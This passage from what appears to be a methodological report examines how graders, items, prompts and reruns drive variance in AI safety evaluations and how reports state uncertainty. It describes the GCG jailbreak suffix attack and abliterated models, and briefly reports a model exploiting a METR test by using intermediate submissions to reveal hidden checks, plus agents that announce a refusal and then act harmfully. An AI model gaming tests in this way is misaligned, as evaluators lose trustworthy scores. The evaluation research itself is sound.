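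## Studies that measure several sources at once, and reruns of published results

Most of the studies described so far changed one source of variation and held the others fixed. Their results are hard to use for ranking the sources, because the models, prompts and graders differed between studies. A few studies vary several sources in one experiment. Their results differ on which source is largest, mostly because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

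### Graders and items on AILuminate

Messing published the most detailed breakdown of variance for a safety test in April 2026 and later revised it. Messing took 36 prompts from AILuminate, three for each of 12 kinds of hazard, and collected one answer to each prompt from each of four models: GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. Dropping three refusals left 141 responses. Three grading models labelled every response eight times under each combination of five wordings of the grading instructions and three temperatures, producing 50,760 labels.

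The revised version divides the variance of the average score like this:

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Some graders are stricter overall | 43.8% |
| Differences between items | 20.8% |
| Graders disagree about particular responses | 16.7% |
| A wording of the instructions affects some graders more than others | 12.4% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

The three terms that involve differences between graders add up to 72.9%. When Messing left out each grader in turn, the grader-related share stayed between 68% and 83%, so one odd grader can't explain the result.

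The 12.4% also helps explain an apparent conflict between two studies. In Messing's data, the average effect of the instructions' wording is small, since it falls under "everything else". Yet in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, rewording alone changed one model's harm rate by as much as 20.1 points. That study's main test used a single grader, so it couldn't separate a wording's average effect across graders from its effect specific to that grader. In Messing's data, the grader-specific effect is larger. The 20.1 points are also the worst case among six models, whereas a variance share is a kind of average.

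### What the AILuminate figures leave out

Each of Messing's items is a prompt paired with one stored response, so the 20.8% for items combines differences in how dangerous the prompts are, differences in how safe the four models are, and any unusually good or bad responses the models gave. The analysis can't separate these sources. The average is over four models, so it doesn't describe any one model's score.

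The temperature and repetition terms cover only the grader's temperature and repeated calls to the grader. Both terms are small, but they don't measure how much a tested model's safety varies from one response to the next.

The division also depends on very few responses. About 94% of the labels were "safe", and the graders agreed unanimously on most responses. According to Messing, the boundary cases that drive the result make up about 6% of the items, which is eight or nine responses. Another sample of 36 prompts could easily contain half or twice as many boundary cases.

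Because so few labels were "unsafe", the share of variance attributed to each source depends heavily on the choice of scale. In the April version, disagreement about particular responses made up 44% of the variance of a single label under a linear model and 87% under a logistic one.

AILuminate's official scores come from an ensemble of graders, so these shares may not apply to them. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for the work. The finding that grading is the weak point is unflattering to a safety benchmark, so there is no obvious sign that the funding biased it.

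### How the size of the test changes the shares

The April version of Messing's paper attributes 43.9% of the variance of one label to disagreement about particular responses. The revised version attributes 43.8% of the variance of the average to differences in overall strictness. The two percentages measure different things and are close only by coincidence.

Averaging over 141 responses reduces the variance from graders' disagreements about particular responses, but not the variance from differences in their overall strictness. Based on the revised shares, disagreement about the particular response has roughly 54 times the variance of overall strictness on a single label, but less than half the variance of overall strictness after averaging.

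The table takes the four largest components from the revised version, sets the rest aside, and changes only the number of responses.

| Source | 14 responses | 141 responses | 1,410 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall strictness | 10% | 47% | 73% |
| Grader's reaction to the wording | 3% | 13% | 21% |
| Disagreement about particular responses | 39% | 18% | 3% |
| Items | 48% | 22% | 3% |

The finding that graders account for 44% of the variance is specific to a test with 141 responses and this set of graders, wordings and repetitions, and doesn't describe AILuminate or graders in general.

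The same thing happens in the MT-Bench data of Zhu and colleagues, who did resample the tested models. For Qwen 2.5 7B, differences between questions made up 36% of the variance of a single score, graders 22% and repeated responses 6%; the rest was unexplained. For the average over 80 questions, with one response to each and one grader, questions made up 2% of the variance, graders 96% and repeated responses 0.3%. The variance from repeated responses was also lower for GPT-5.2, at 0.08, than for the two weaker models, Qwen (0.27) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.24).

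The share of variance that a factor explains can depend on what else the experiment varies, even when the kind of outcome is the same. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a study of AI grading in wargames, reports that the method of adjudication explained 0.2% of the variance in one design and 4.2% in another. The first design used two grading models, while the second used one grading model inside different software. In the second design, the interaction between method and software explained 0.0% of the variance, although individual rulings clearly flipped. The flips cancelled out in the average, so breaking down the variance of the average couldn't detect them.

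### Why items dominate on MMLU

Messing applied the same framework to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and got a very different result. Differences between questions within a subject made up 72.2% of the variance of the average score, and differences between subjects made up another 7.7%.

MMLU has an answer key, so grader disagreement adds no variance. This time the tested models did answer repeatedly. Three models each answered 200 questions eight times under every combination of four prompt wordings and three temperatures, which gives 96 answers per question from each model. Averaging over that many answers removes almost all the variance from luck in individual answers, which leaves the questions as the remaining source.

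The small share for prompt wording depends on which wordings Messing chose to include. Messing wrote a fifth version that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, and many of the model's answers were cut off before they reached one. Messing excluded this version for failing the format requirement. Including it and counting the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the wording-related share to 70%.

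Excluding it seems right, since nobody would choose that prompt for a multiple-choice test. But one bad template can outweigh every other source of variance, and an evaluator who uses only one template can't detect this.

### Why responses dominate in Wang's comparisons

In a December 2025 paper, later revised, Wang measured the noise in the difference between two models' scores on the same questions. The data cover more than 100,000 pairs of models on many capability tests. Randomness in the responses usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions.

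On MATH500, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from response randomness. Variance is the square of standard error, so question choice typically accounted for less than a fifth of the total variance. When two training runs from the same checkpoint were compared on software repairs, the ratio of standard errors was about a sixth, so question choice accounted for under 3% of the variance.

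Pairing removes most of the variation between questions but none of the randomness in each response. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one response per problem. Either pairing or averaging over many responses lowers that to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

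The pattern has exceptions. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, most of the noise came from randomness in the responses at a temperature of 0.8, and from the choice of questions at 0.2. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

Wang's data come only from tests with correct answers, and safety tests may behave differently. Two developers can set different limits on what their models will help with, so that one model always helps with a request that the other always refuses. Pairing can't remove this variation between items, because it reflects a real difference between the models. Wang's result is therefore most likely to hold for comparisons between versions of one model.

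### The same test under three designs

The 400-prompt test shows that the results don't contradict each other. Its within-item variance is 0.025, its between-item variance is 0.065, and the graders' average strictness has a standard deviation of three points. Each row applies one study's type of design to this test.

| Design | Items | Responses | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stored response per item, one grader drawn from the pool (similar to AILuminate) | 20%, including responses | Not separable | 80% |
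| Ten responses per item, perfect grading (similar to MMLU) | 96% | 4% | None |
| Old version minus new version, one response per item, perfect grading (similar to Wang) | 24% | 76% | None |

The model behaves identically in the first two rows, and the third adds only the safer version described earlier. Each source is the largest in one row. An evaluator deciding what to fix should therefore copy the study whose design matches the claim. Messing's AILuminate analysis and the MT-Bench one match a published harm rate from a single grader. Wang's is closer for a claim that version 2 is safer than version 1, as long as the grader treats both versions alike.

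### When a model writes the prompts

Some safety tests don't use fixed prompts. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), an "auditor" model plays the user in a conversation with the tested model, and a grader rates the transcript. The auditor adds another source of variance because it writes the messages the tested model responds to.

The experiment used eight Norwegian scenarios on safety and law, ten runs per combination, and local Qwen models as the tested model, auditor and grader. The tested models came in a normal version and an "abliterated" one, with its refusal behaviour removed. Gautam and colleagues report partial eta squared, the share of variance a factor explains once the effects of the other factors are set aside, as 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the grader. Each share is of a different total, so together they can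 add up to more than 1.

The tested model ranks first partly because half of the models had been deliberately broken. Among the normal models alone, the grader's figure was 0.69. That figure is more relevant to someone choosing between two products, since neither is likely to be abliterated. The results also depend on the pool of auditors and graders. When Gautam and colleagues let GPT-5 fill both roles, the figures became 0.46 for the tested model, 0.39 for the auditor and 0.18 for the grader.

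They also argue that ten runs are enough. For normal models, the score from one run was typically 8.3 points (out of 100) away from the ten-run average, and the average of nine runs was only 0.9 points away. But those nine runs are part of the same ten, so their average is always one-ninth as far from the ten-run average as the omitted run is. The gap would therefore shrink ninefold, here from 8.3 to 0.9, whatever the data looked like.

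If the runs are independent, an average of ten would typically be about 2.8 points from the long-run average. The differences in the case study range from 5 to 20 points, so an average of ten is precise enough for the larger ones but unreliable for the smallest.

### One attack, six implementations

Rerunning a published test shows how much its score can vary in practice. A rerun is most useful when it's clear what changed between the two runs.

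Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without a system message, trying six versions in total. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a request. The token filter in the table determines which characters the string may contain. A request counts as broken if any attempt during the search succeeds.

| Chat template | Token filter | Precision | Attack success rate |
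|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's | Strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Hugging Face's default | Strict | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta's | From the nanoGCG software | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta's | Allows non-ASCII characters | 16-bit | 73% |
| Meta's | Strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system message | Strict | 16-bit | 47% |

With a system message, the success rate ranges from 71% to 85%. Beyer and colleagues describe every version as a best effort that a researcher might make. So if one paper reports 85% for the undefended model and another reports 71% with a new defence, the defence may have had no effect.

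The table has no error bars, and the one-point gap between two of the filters could be chance. It also shows the effect of changing only one or two settings at a time, so changing more at once could spread the results further.

The template and the system message are part of the prompt wording, the filter changes which items the attack can produce, and the 8-bit version is arguably a different model. None of this variation comes from the model's randomness or the grader, and an evaluator who reruns one implementation many times will never see it.

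*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reimplemented published attacks. The six that fell furthest short of their published success rates were 16.2 percentage points below them on average, and a more careful implementation reduced that gap to 7.6 points. Some of the improvement may be due to chance, since the six were chosen for having the worst first results.

### Three institutes, one model

Government institutes had the same difficulty when they first tested a model together. In a pilot described by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran Llama 3.1 405B on capability tests. These weren't safety tests, but the Network was unusually open about what went wrong.

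On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, Singapore first got 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to how the software extracted the final answer and how long the model could write. After they aligned both, Singapore's score was 96.2%. The extraction step acts as the grader and the length limit is a decoding setting, so the rerun changed two sources of variance at once, and the 6.3-point increase cannot be divided between them.

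On SQuAD2.0, a reading test, the three scores were 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7. For this test, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The American team asked the model to reason before answering and spent extra time tuning its instructions, while the other two used basic instructions. The British and American margins of error were 0.4 and 0.3 points. These margins don't include variation from the choice of prompt.

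### Regrading the Japanese responses

The network's next exercise did test safety, in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Japanese institute had people relabel 400 Japanese responses from each of two models. The prompts came from AILuminate. This is one of the cleanest regradings available, because only the grader changed.

| | Automated grader | People |
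|---|---|---|
| Model 1, unacceptable | 41 (10.3%) | 81 (20.3%) |
| Model 2, unacceptable | 11 (2.8%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Model 1, refusals | 67 (16.8%) | 152 (38.0%) |
| Model 2, refusals | 150 (37.5%) | 224 (56.0%) |

The harm rate doubled for one model and nearly tripled for the other. Model 2 looks safer either way, but the gap grows from 7.5 points to 12.8. Measured against the human labels, the grader missed about half of Model 1's unacceptable responses and almost two thirds of Model 2's. Across the whole exercise, disagreements most often involved responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content.

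The annotators never overruled the grader in either set when it labelled a response "unacceptable" or "refusal". That would be surprising from independent raters, but these annotators could see the grader's labels and which model had written each response, so they may have accepted its harsher labels. The grader's misses are harder to explain by this bias, because annotators who lean towards the grader's label would find fewer of them.

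The grader's error rate also varied by language. Across all the datasets in the exercise, its labels differed from human labels on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15.0% of Telugu responses, but on at most 5% in four of the ten languages. A single correction for all ten languages would therefore have been wrong for most of them. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' earlier summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), notes that the automated results had looked fairly comparable across languages until experts reviewed them.

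### Agents under changed conditions

The third joint exercise moved on to agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with two grading models and human annotators. An agent failed if it carried out even part of a harmful task or refused a harmless one, so the failure rate includes unnecessary refusals as well as harmful actions.

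UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* found that its two graders disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient than people in most languages. Both rates are higher than the rate for any language in the chat exercise, although the two exercises used different models, tasks and graders. One plausible reason is that a grader has to follow a whole sequence of tool calls, in which an agent can announce a refusal and then take the harmful action anyway.

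A separate part of the exercise tested the hacking skills of two open models. The institutes agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task at a temperature of 0.7, then varied the settings. Raising the temperature lowered one model's accuracy and barely affected the other's. Doubling the 2.5-million-token limit produced almost no extra successes. The agents hit faults in their virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. These tasks could still be solved by other routes, so the faults didn't necessarily cause the failures, but the faults probably made the models look somewhat less capable than they are.

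Messing reanalysed 22,198 trials from Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which 17 models worked inside six different harnesses (the programs that pass commands and results between a model and its computer). Some models did better in one harness and some in another, and this variation had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's own intervals, which reflect only reruns of the same 89 tasks, separate four of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. When Messing also included variation from the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

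## How a report should state its uncertainty

Terminal-Bench's published intervals correctly show how much a model's score would change if the model repeated the same 89 tasks. They mislead only readers who want to know which model is better at command-line work in general. Readers can misread intervals on safety scores in the same way, so an evaluator has to decide what a score is meant to show before calculating its interval.

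### Matching the interval to the claim

The table applies four claims to the 400-prompt test, with one response per prompt. To keep the claims comparable, it assumes that graders differ only in average strictness, and only the third row allows for that difference.

| Claim | What could have turned out differently | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate on these exact prompts is 10% | Responses | 0.8 points | 8.5% to 11.5% |
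| The harm rate on requests of this kind is 10% | Responses, prompts | 1.5 points | 7.1% to 12.9% |
| The same, whichever grader from the pool does the labelling | Responses, prompts, grader | 3.4 points | 3.4% to 16.6% |
| The new version's harm rate is 2.5 points lower on requests of this kind | Responses, prompts (the same for both versions) | 1.1 points | 0.3 to 4.7 points |

Sometimes a report should make only the narrowest claim, which covers just the items tested. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are public, where only those questions matter. Safety regression tests are similar. For example, OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks that testers had found in earlier periods. If the question is whether the fixes for those attacks still hold, there is no wider population of prompts, and the interval should exclude the variance between items.

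For most other claims, leaving out the variation from the choice of questions is a serious error. Wang imagines two models that each give the same answers on every run, one getting 50 of 100 questions right and the other 52. Reruns would show no variation, so an interval based only on reruns would make the two-question lead look certain. But with a fresh set of 100 questions, either model's total would typically change by about five correct answers.

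### Interval, sensitivity table or correction

A source of variance belongs in the interval if the evaluator sampled from a larger population and the claim covers that whole population. Prompts and responses usually meet this condition, and so do the responses that people label to check the grader.

The evaluator deliberately chooses the grader model, the temperature and the rule for partial compliance. For these choices, Messing recommends either averaging over several options or reporting how sensitive the score is to the choice. With only two or three options, a table of the score under each is better than an average, since readers can pick the option that matches their situation.

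A capability test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much such a table can matter. The independent evaluator METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, Sol sometimes exploited the test, for example by using intermediate submissions to reveal hidden checks. The estimate was 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours) when those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours when they were left out, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. The last two estimates lie outside the interval, which covers only sampling error under the first scoring rule. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

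A comparison of two models needs its own kind of sensitivity check. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, run both models under every combination of a set of reasonable settings and count how often each one scores higher. Their measure is

$$\rho = \frac{\min(N_+, N_-)}{N}$$

where $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of combinations that favour each model and $N$ is the total. It is zero if neither model ever overtakes the other, and 0.5 if the combinations split evenly.

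They tried this on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and five benchmarks, varying the prompt template, decoding, number of worked examples and scoring rule. On every benchmark, at least one pair of models changed order. On XSTest, which measures needless refusals, all six possible rankings of the three models appeared. A weakness of the measure is that it counts a reversal by a tenth of a point as much as one by ten points. Two nearly equal models will almost always change places somewhere, so a report should also give the size of the differences.

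An error with a known direction calls for a correction, because a wider interval would still be centred on the wrong number. The usual case is a grader that people have checked and found too strict. OpenAI corrects for answer length on HealthBench, a test of health advice in which longer answers tend to score higher. On the version for clinicians, it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This lowers GPT-6 Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7, and OpenAI reports both scores. An interval calculated from the original runs would not have allowed for the misconfiguration that led OpenAI to replace Astra's HealthBench values 19 days after publication, a change it recorded in a log.

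### What published reports do

Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and three annotation studies, and found that no benchmark separated the variance from prompts, temperature and their interactions. The agent benchmarks SWE-bench and Tau-bench report scores without intervals. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena account for the sampling of items, while MLE-bench, PaperBench, Vals.ai and Terminal-Bench 2.0 account only for variation between reruns.

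OpenAI acknowledges the problem with reruns in its GPT-5 system card (August 2025), which Messing quotes. The card's intervals come from resampling the model's attempts at each problem, and OpenAI warns that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". The warning is correct, but readers can't tell from it how much too tight the intervals are. In the 400-prompt test, the rerun interval is about half as wide as it should be for a claim about harmful requests in general. Messing advises treating rerun-only intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

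Messing's broader intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0 overlap for all 16 neighbouring pairs, but this doesn't mean that the 17 models are equally good. Neighbours in a ranking are the hardest models to tell apart, and even the narrow intervals did not separate 12 of the pairs. The broadest intervals also allow for a change of harness, which is irrelevant to a company that has already chosen one. That company should use Messing's intermediate interval, which accounts for the choice of tasks and compares the models task by task under a single harness.

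System cards from 2026 are better in places, but the main disallowed-content table in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still gives scores for seven models in eight categories to three decimal places, without intervals. A reader can work out some of the missing information from the scores. All seven gore scores match whole numbers of responses out of 65, so the test probably had 65 responses per model. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 0.708 would then be 46 safe responses out of 65, with a 95% interval of roughly 59% to 80%.

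OpenAI names gore as the one category where the new models did worse than their predecessors. That is hard to dispute for the two smaller models, Terra and Luna, which scored at least 20 points below GPT-5.5. Sol's drop was only 9 points and could be chance. Wang found that, on many capability tests, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score, which here is 5 to 6 points. By that rule of thumb, Sol's drop is less than two standard errors.

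The same card has a more promising method. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. The conversations are close to a random sample of real use, except that they exclude those with images and those from users who don't share their data, so they suit a claim about everyday harm much better than a benchmark does. OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 itself and comparing the results with GPT-5.5's original replies. The simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

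OpenAI used Fisher's exact test at a significance level of 0.1 to decide which changes were real, without correcting for the number of comparisons. If none of the ten categories had really changed, up to one would still be expected to look significant by chance. Two changes were significant at this level, a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% and a fall in disallowed mental health responses from 0.03% to 0.02%. Both are better treated as reasons to investigate further than as findings.

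OpenAI reported 95% intervals for GPT-6 Astra on its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, but not in its table of misaligned actions in simulated workplaces. Several of Astra's rates in that table are 0.0%, including the rate of destructive actions. After zero failures in $n$ independent tests, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about $3/n$, so a model with no failures in 100 tests could still have a true failure rate of 3%. OpenAI warns, about a different test in the same card, that observing no attacks doesn't prove the model would always respect its limits. Giving the upper limit would also show readers how high the true rate could plausibly be.

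Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a ± figure with most rates for harmful and benign requests. The table captions don't specify whether it covers reruns, prompts or both, or whether it is a standard error or a 95% margin. On child-safety requests through the API, Fable 5.1's harmless response rate was 99.90% ± 0.15%, a range that extends above 100%. Rates of exactly 100% have no ± figure. The usual normal formula produces both results near 0% and 100%, where it doesn't work.

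Anthropic dropped two tasks from a cybersecurity test with an automated attacker, added seven and upgraded a grader. It then rightly reran four models instead of comparing new scores with old ones. It also chose eight runs per model to narrow the error bars, though extra runs can't reduce the error from the choice of tasks.

### How many responses per item

An evaluator with a fixed budget can buy more items or more responses per item. Suppose that each item costs $c_I$ to write and check, and each response costs $c_R$ to generate and grade. Then $n$ items with $r$ responses each cost $n(c_I + r c_R)$. If the variance between items is $\sigma^2_b$ and the variance within items is $\sigma^2_w$, the variance of the harm rate for a budget $B$ is

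$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\sigma^2_b + \frac{\sigma^2_w}{r}\right)(c_I + r\,c_R)$$

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on $r$. One is $\sigma^2_b\,c_R\,r$, which grows with the number of responses, and the other is $\sigma^2_w\,c_I/r$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_w\,c_I}{\sigma^2_b\,c_R}}$$

In the 400-prompt test, the variance is 0.025 within items and 0.065 between them. If an item costs ten times as much as a response, the best number of responses per item is √(10 × 0.025/0.065), or about 2. The table compares designs that cost the same as 400 items with one response each.

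| Responses per item | Items the budget buys | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1.50 points |
| 2 | 367 | 1.45 points |
| 3 | 338 | 1.47 points |
| 5 | 293 | 1.54 points |
| 10 | 220 | 1.75 points |

The differences between one, two and three responses per item are tiny. The better reason to collect two is that the evaluator can't estimate the within-item variance from a single response per item.

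The best number of responses per prompt depends heavily on costs. If another prompt costs no more than another response, the formula gives 0.6, so one response per prompt is enough. This fits Messing's experiment on MMLU, where using each question three times left 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a design that added more questions before repeating any.

Automated attacks are at the other extreme. Beyer and colleagues calculate that the GCG attack needs 256,000 forward passes through the model for each prompt. Generating and grading a 500-token response takes about 1,000 passes if the grader also writes 500 tokens. With the variances of the 400-prompt test, it would be best to generate about 10 responses to each attacked prompt.

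A noisy grader also makes repetition more useful, because its errors add to the variance within items. If the grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and its errors are independent across responses, the best number of responses per item in the example rises from 2 to between 4 and 5. For the paired comparison of the old and new versions with perfect grading, the best number is about 4 per item from each version, because pairing removes much of the variance between items.

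None of this applies to a claim about a fixed set of prompts. The variance between prompts doesn't add to the uncertainty of such a claim, so the whole budget should go to sampling responses to those prompts.

### A workable design

An evaluator can learn most of what a report needs without crossing every factor with every other, by studying the smaller sources on subsamples:

1. Collect two responses to each of the 400 items at the settings that users get, and have one grader label all 800.
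2. Have the same grader label 100 of the stored responses again, and have two other graders label a random 200.
3. Have people read every response that the main grader flagged and a random sample of the rest, without seeing the grader's labels.
4. Collect one more response to each item under a second serving condition, such as another hosting company, and have the main grader label those too.

The whole design takes 1,200 responses and 1,700 grader calls. In the example below, it also takes 275 human labels if people read 175 of the unflagged responses. The paired rerun in step 4 uses default settings because it tests whether the published score would change. If the model allows greedy decoding, a greedy rerun is more sensitive to differences between servers because it removes the sampling variation that hides them.

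### The 400-prompt test as a report

The report might open with this sentence: "At default settings and without a system prompt, 10.0% of the model's responses to harmful requests of this kind were harmful by our annotators' standard (95% interval 6.8% to 13.2%)." The table, whose values are all invented, would follow.

| Source | Size (invented) | How the evaluator measured it | What the evaluator did not measure |
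|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | 1.27 points of standard error | Spread of the item averages, minus the part due to luck | Languages and kinds of request missing from the set |
| Model's randomness | 0.56 points of standard error | Two responses per item | Harmful responses too rare to appear in two tries |
| Grader's bias | 2.5 points too high, now corrected; the correction adds 0.86 points of standard error | People read 100 flagged responses (64 harmful) and 175 of the 700 unflagged ones (4 harmful) | Mistakes that all the annotators make |
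| Grader's inconsistency | 4 labels in 100 changed, worth 0.5 points of standard error before correction | A second call on 100 stored responses | Later changes to the grading model |
| Choice of grader | 9.5%, 12.5% and 15.5% before correction | Three graders on the same 200 responses | Other graders, other wordings of the instructions |
| Serving condition | 0.5 points higher on the second host (95% interval −2.7 to +3.7) | One more response per item on a second host | Other hosts, later updates |
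| Decoding settings | Unknown | Not measured | Any setting except the default |
| Prompt wording | Unknown | Not measured | Paraphrases, system prompts |

The main grader flagged 100 of the 800 responses (12.5%). People confirmed 64 of these, which is 8% of the total. They also checked a sample of the 700 unflagged responses, and the misses they found, scaled up to all 700, add another 2%, for a corrected rate of 10%.

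The interval combines the standard errors from items, responses and the human check into a total of about 1.63 points, the square root of 1.27² + 0.56² + 0.86². Its upper end is a little optimistic because it depends on only four missed responses. A more exact calculation would put the upper end near 14%.

The interval excludes the choice of grader because the corrected rate follows the annotators' standard whichever grader did the first pass. The table includes it so readers can compare the uncorrected 12.5% with another laboratory's score. The interval also excludes the serving condition because the claim concerns one host. If the claim covered any host, two hosts would be far too few to estimate how much hosts vary. The rerun can't rule out a shift of three points.

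If the same evaluation had used the uncorrected labels and calculated its interval from reruns alone, the estimate would have been 12.5%, with a 95% interval of 10.6% to 14.4%. That interval is narrower than the one in the full report and doesn't contain the true rate of 10%.

### Cost

Messing compared the projected errors of 360 designs for the AILuminate data. The baseline was the usual practice of having one grader label each of 141 stored responses once, with one wording of the instructions. Three graders and three wordings would lower the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings and eight repetitions would lower it by only 5% more, at 120 times the cost.

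Nine times the cost is only 1,269 grader calls instead of 141, with no new responses from the tested models. Even on the same budget, using fewer items and more graders would lower the error by 9%. Most of the extra cost comes from repetition, which barely reduces the error.

The 49% is a rough figure because Messing estimated how much graders vary from only three of them. The ordering of the options is more reliable, since the method identified the best single change every time in simulations under Messing's standard assumptions. The projections cover only precision, and graders can share a mistake, so some of the money should go to human labels.

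There is also a reasonable case for small tests. Beyer and colleagues cite papers that used only 40 or 50 prompts, usually because computing power was limited, and accept that such tests can serve as proofs of concept. Forty prompts are enough to show that a defence has cut an attack's success rate from 80% to 20%, but not from 80% to 70%, because the standard error of that difference is almost 10 points if the results aren't paired by prompt. A confidence interval shows readers this limit, so reporting one matters even more for a small test than for a large one.

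Beyer and colleagues object to small tests mainly because they create work for other researchers. If every paper picks its own subset of prompts, anyone who wants a fair comparison has to rerun all the earlier methods on that subset. They propose that each new dataset include a small fixed subset for quick experiments, and that headline claims use the full set. They admit that reviewers might come to accept results from the small subset, which would remove the incentive to run the full test. To guard against this, they suggest that the dataset's documentation state what claims each part can support.

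### Disclosure templates

Disclosure standards are still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance, open for comment until the end of March 2026, and said consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. NIST asks evaluators, in a separate report on statistics, to define which kind of accuracy they are estimating and to disclose the assumptions of their statistical model.

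Li and colleagues, who propose a template called the GRID card, ran one model on TruthfulQA through three popular evaluation packages with nominally the same configuration. The scores differed by up to 21.7 points because the packages were scoring different things. For example, one compared the probabilities of the full answers, and another compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. A report therefore needs to name the software, its version and the exact scoring rule, as well as the benchmark and its settings.

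The correction by Lee and colleagues implies that any score that depends on an automated grader should be reported with the number of test responses, the uncorrected rate, the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and the number of human labels used to estimate each of those two. Readers can then recompute the correction and its confidence interval. Messing's method adds to this list the variance from each source, estimated in a small pilot study.

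A good report needs all of these proposals because they serve different purposes. Full details of the configuration let another laboratory repeat the test, but they don't show whether the result would hold under a different configuration. A breakdown of the variance shows this for the sources it covers but, as Messing points out, it can't show whether the prompts represent the harm the evaluator set out to measure.

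A report should also disclose how many configurations the evaluator tried. If an evaluator runs $K$ configurations and publishes only the best result, the expected distortion is the average maximum of $K$ standard normal draws multiplied by the standard deviation between configurations. With five graders whose strictness has a standard deviation of three points, publishing the lowest harm rate would understate the average by about 3.5 points. Messing cites a case in which 27 private variants of Llama 4 were tested on Chatbot Arena before launch and only the top score was published. Li and colleagues guarded against such selection by fixing their settings and measure in a time-stamped record before seeing any results.
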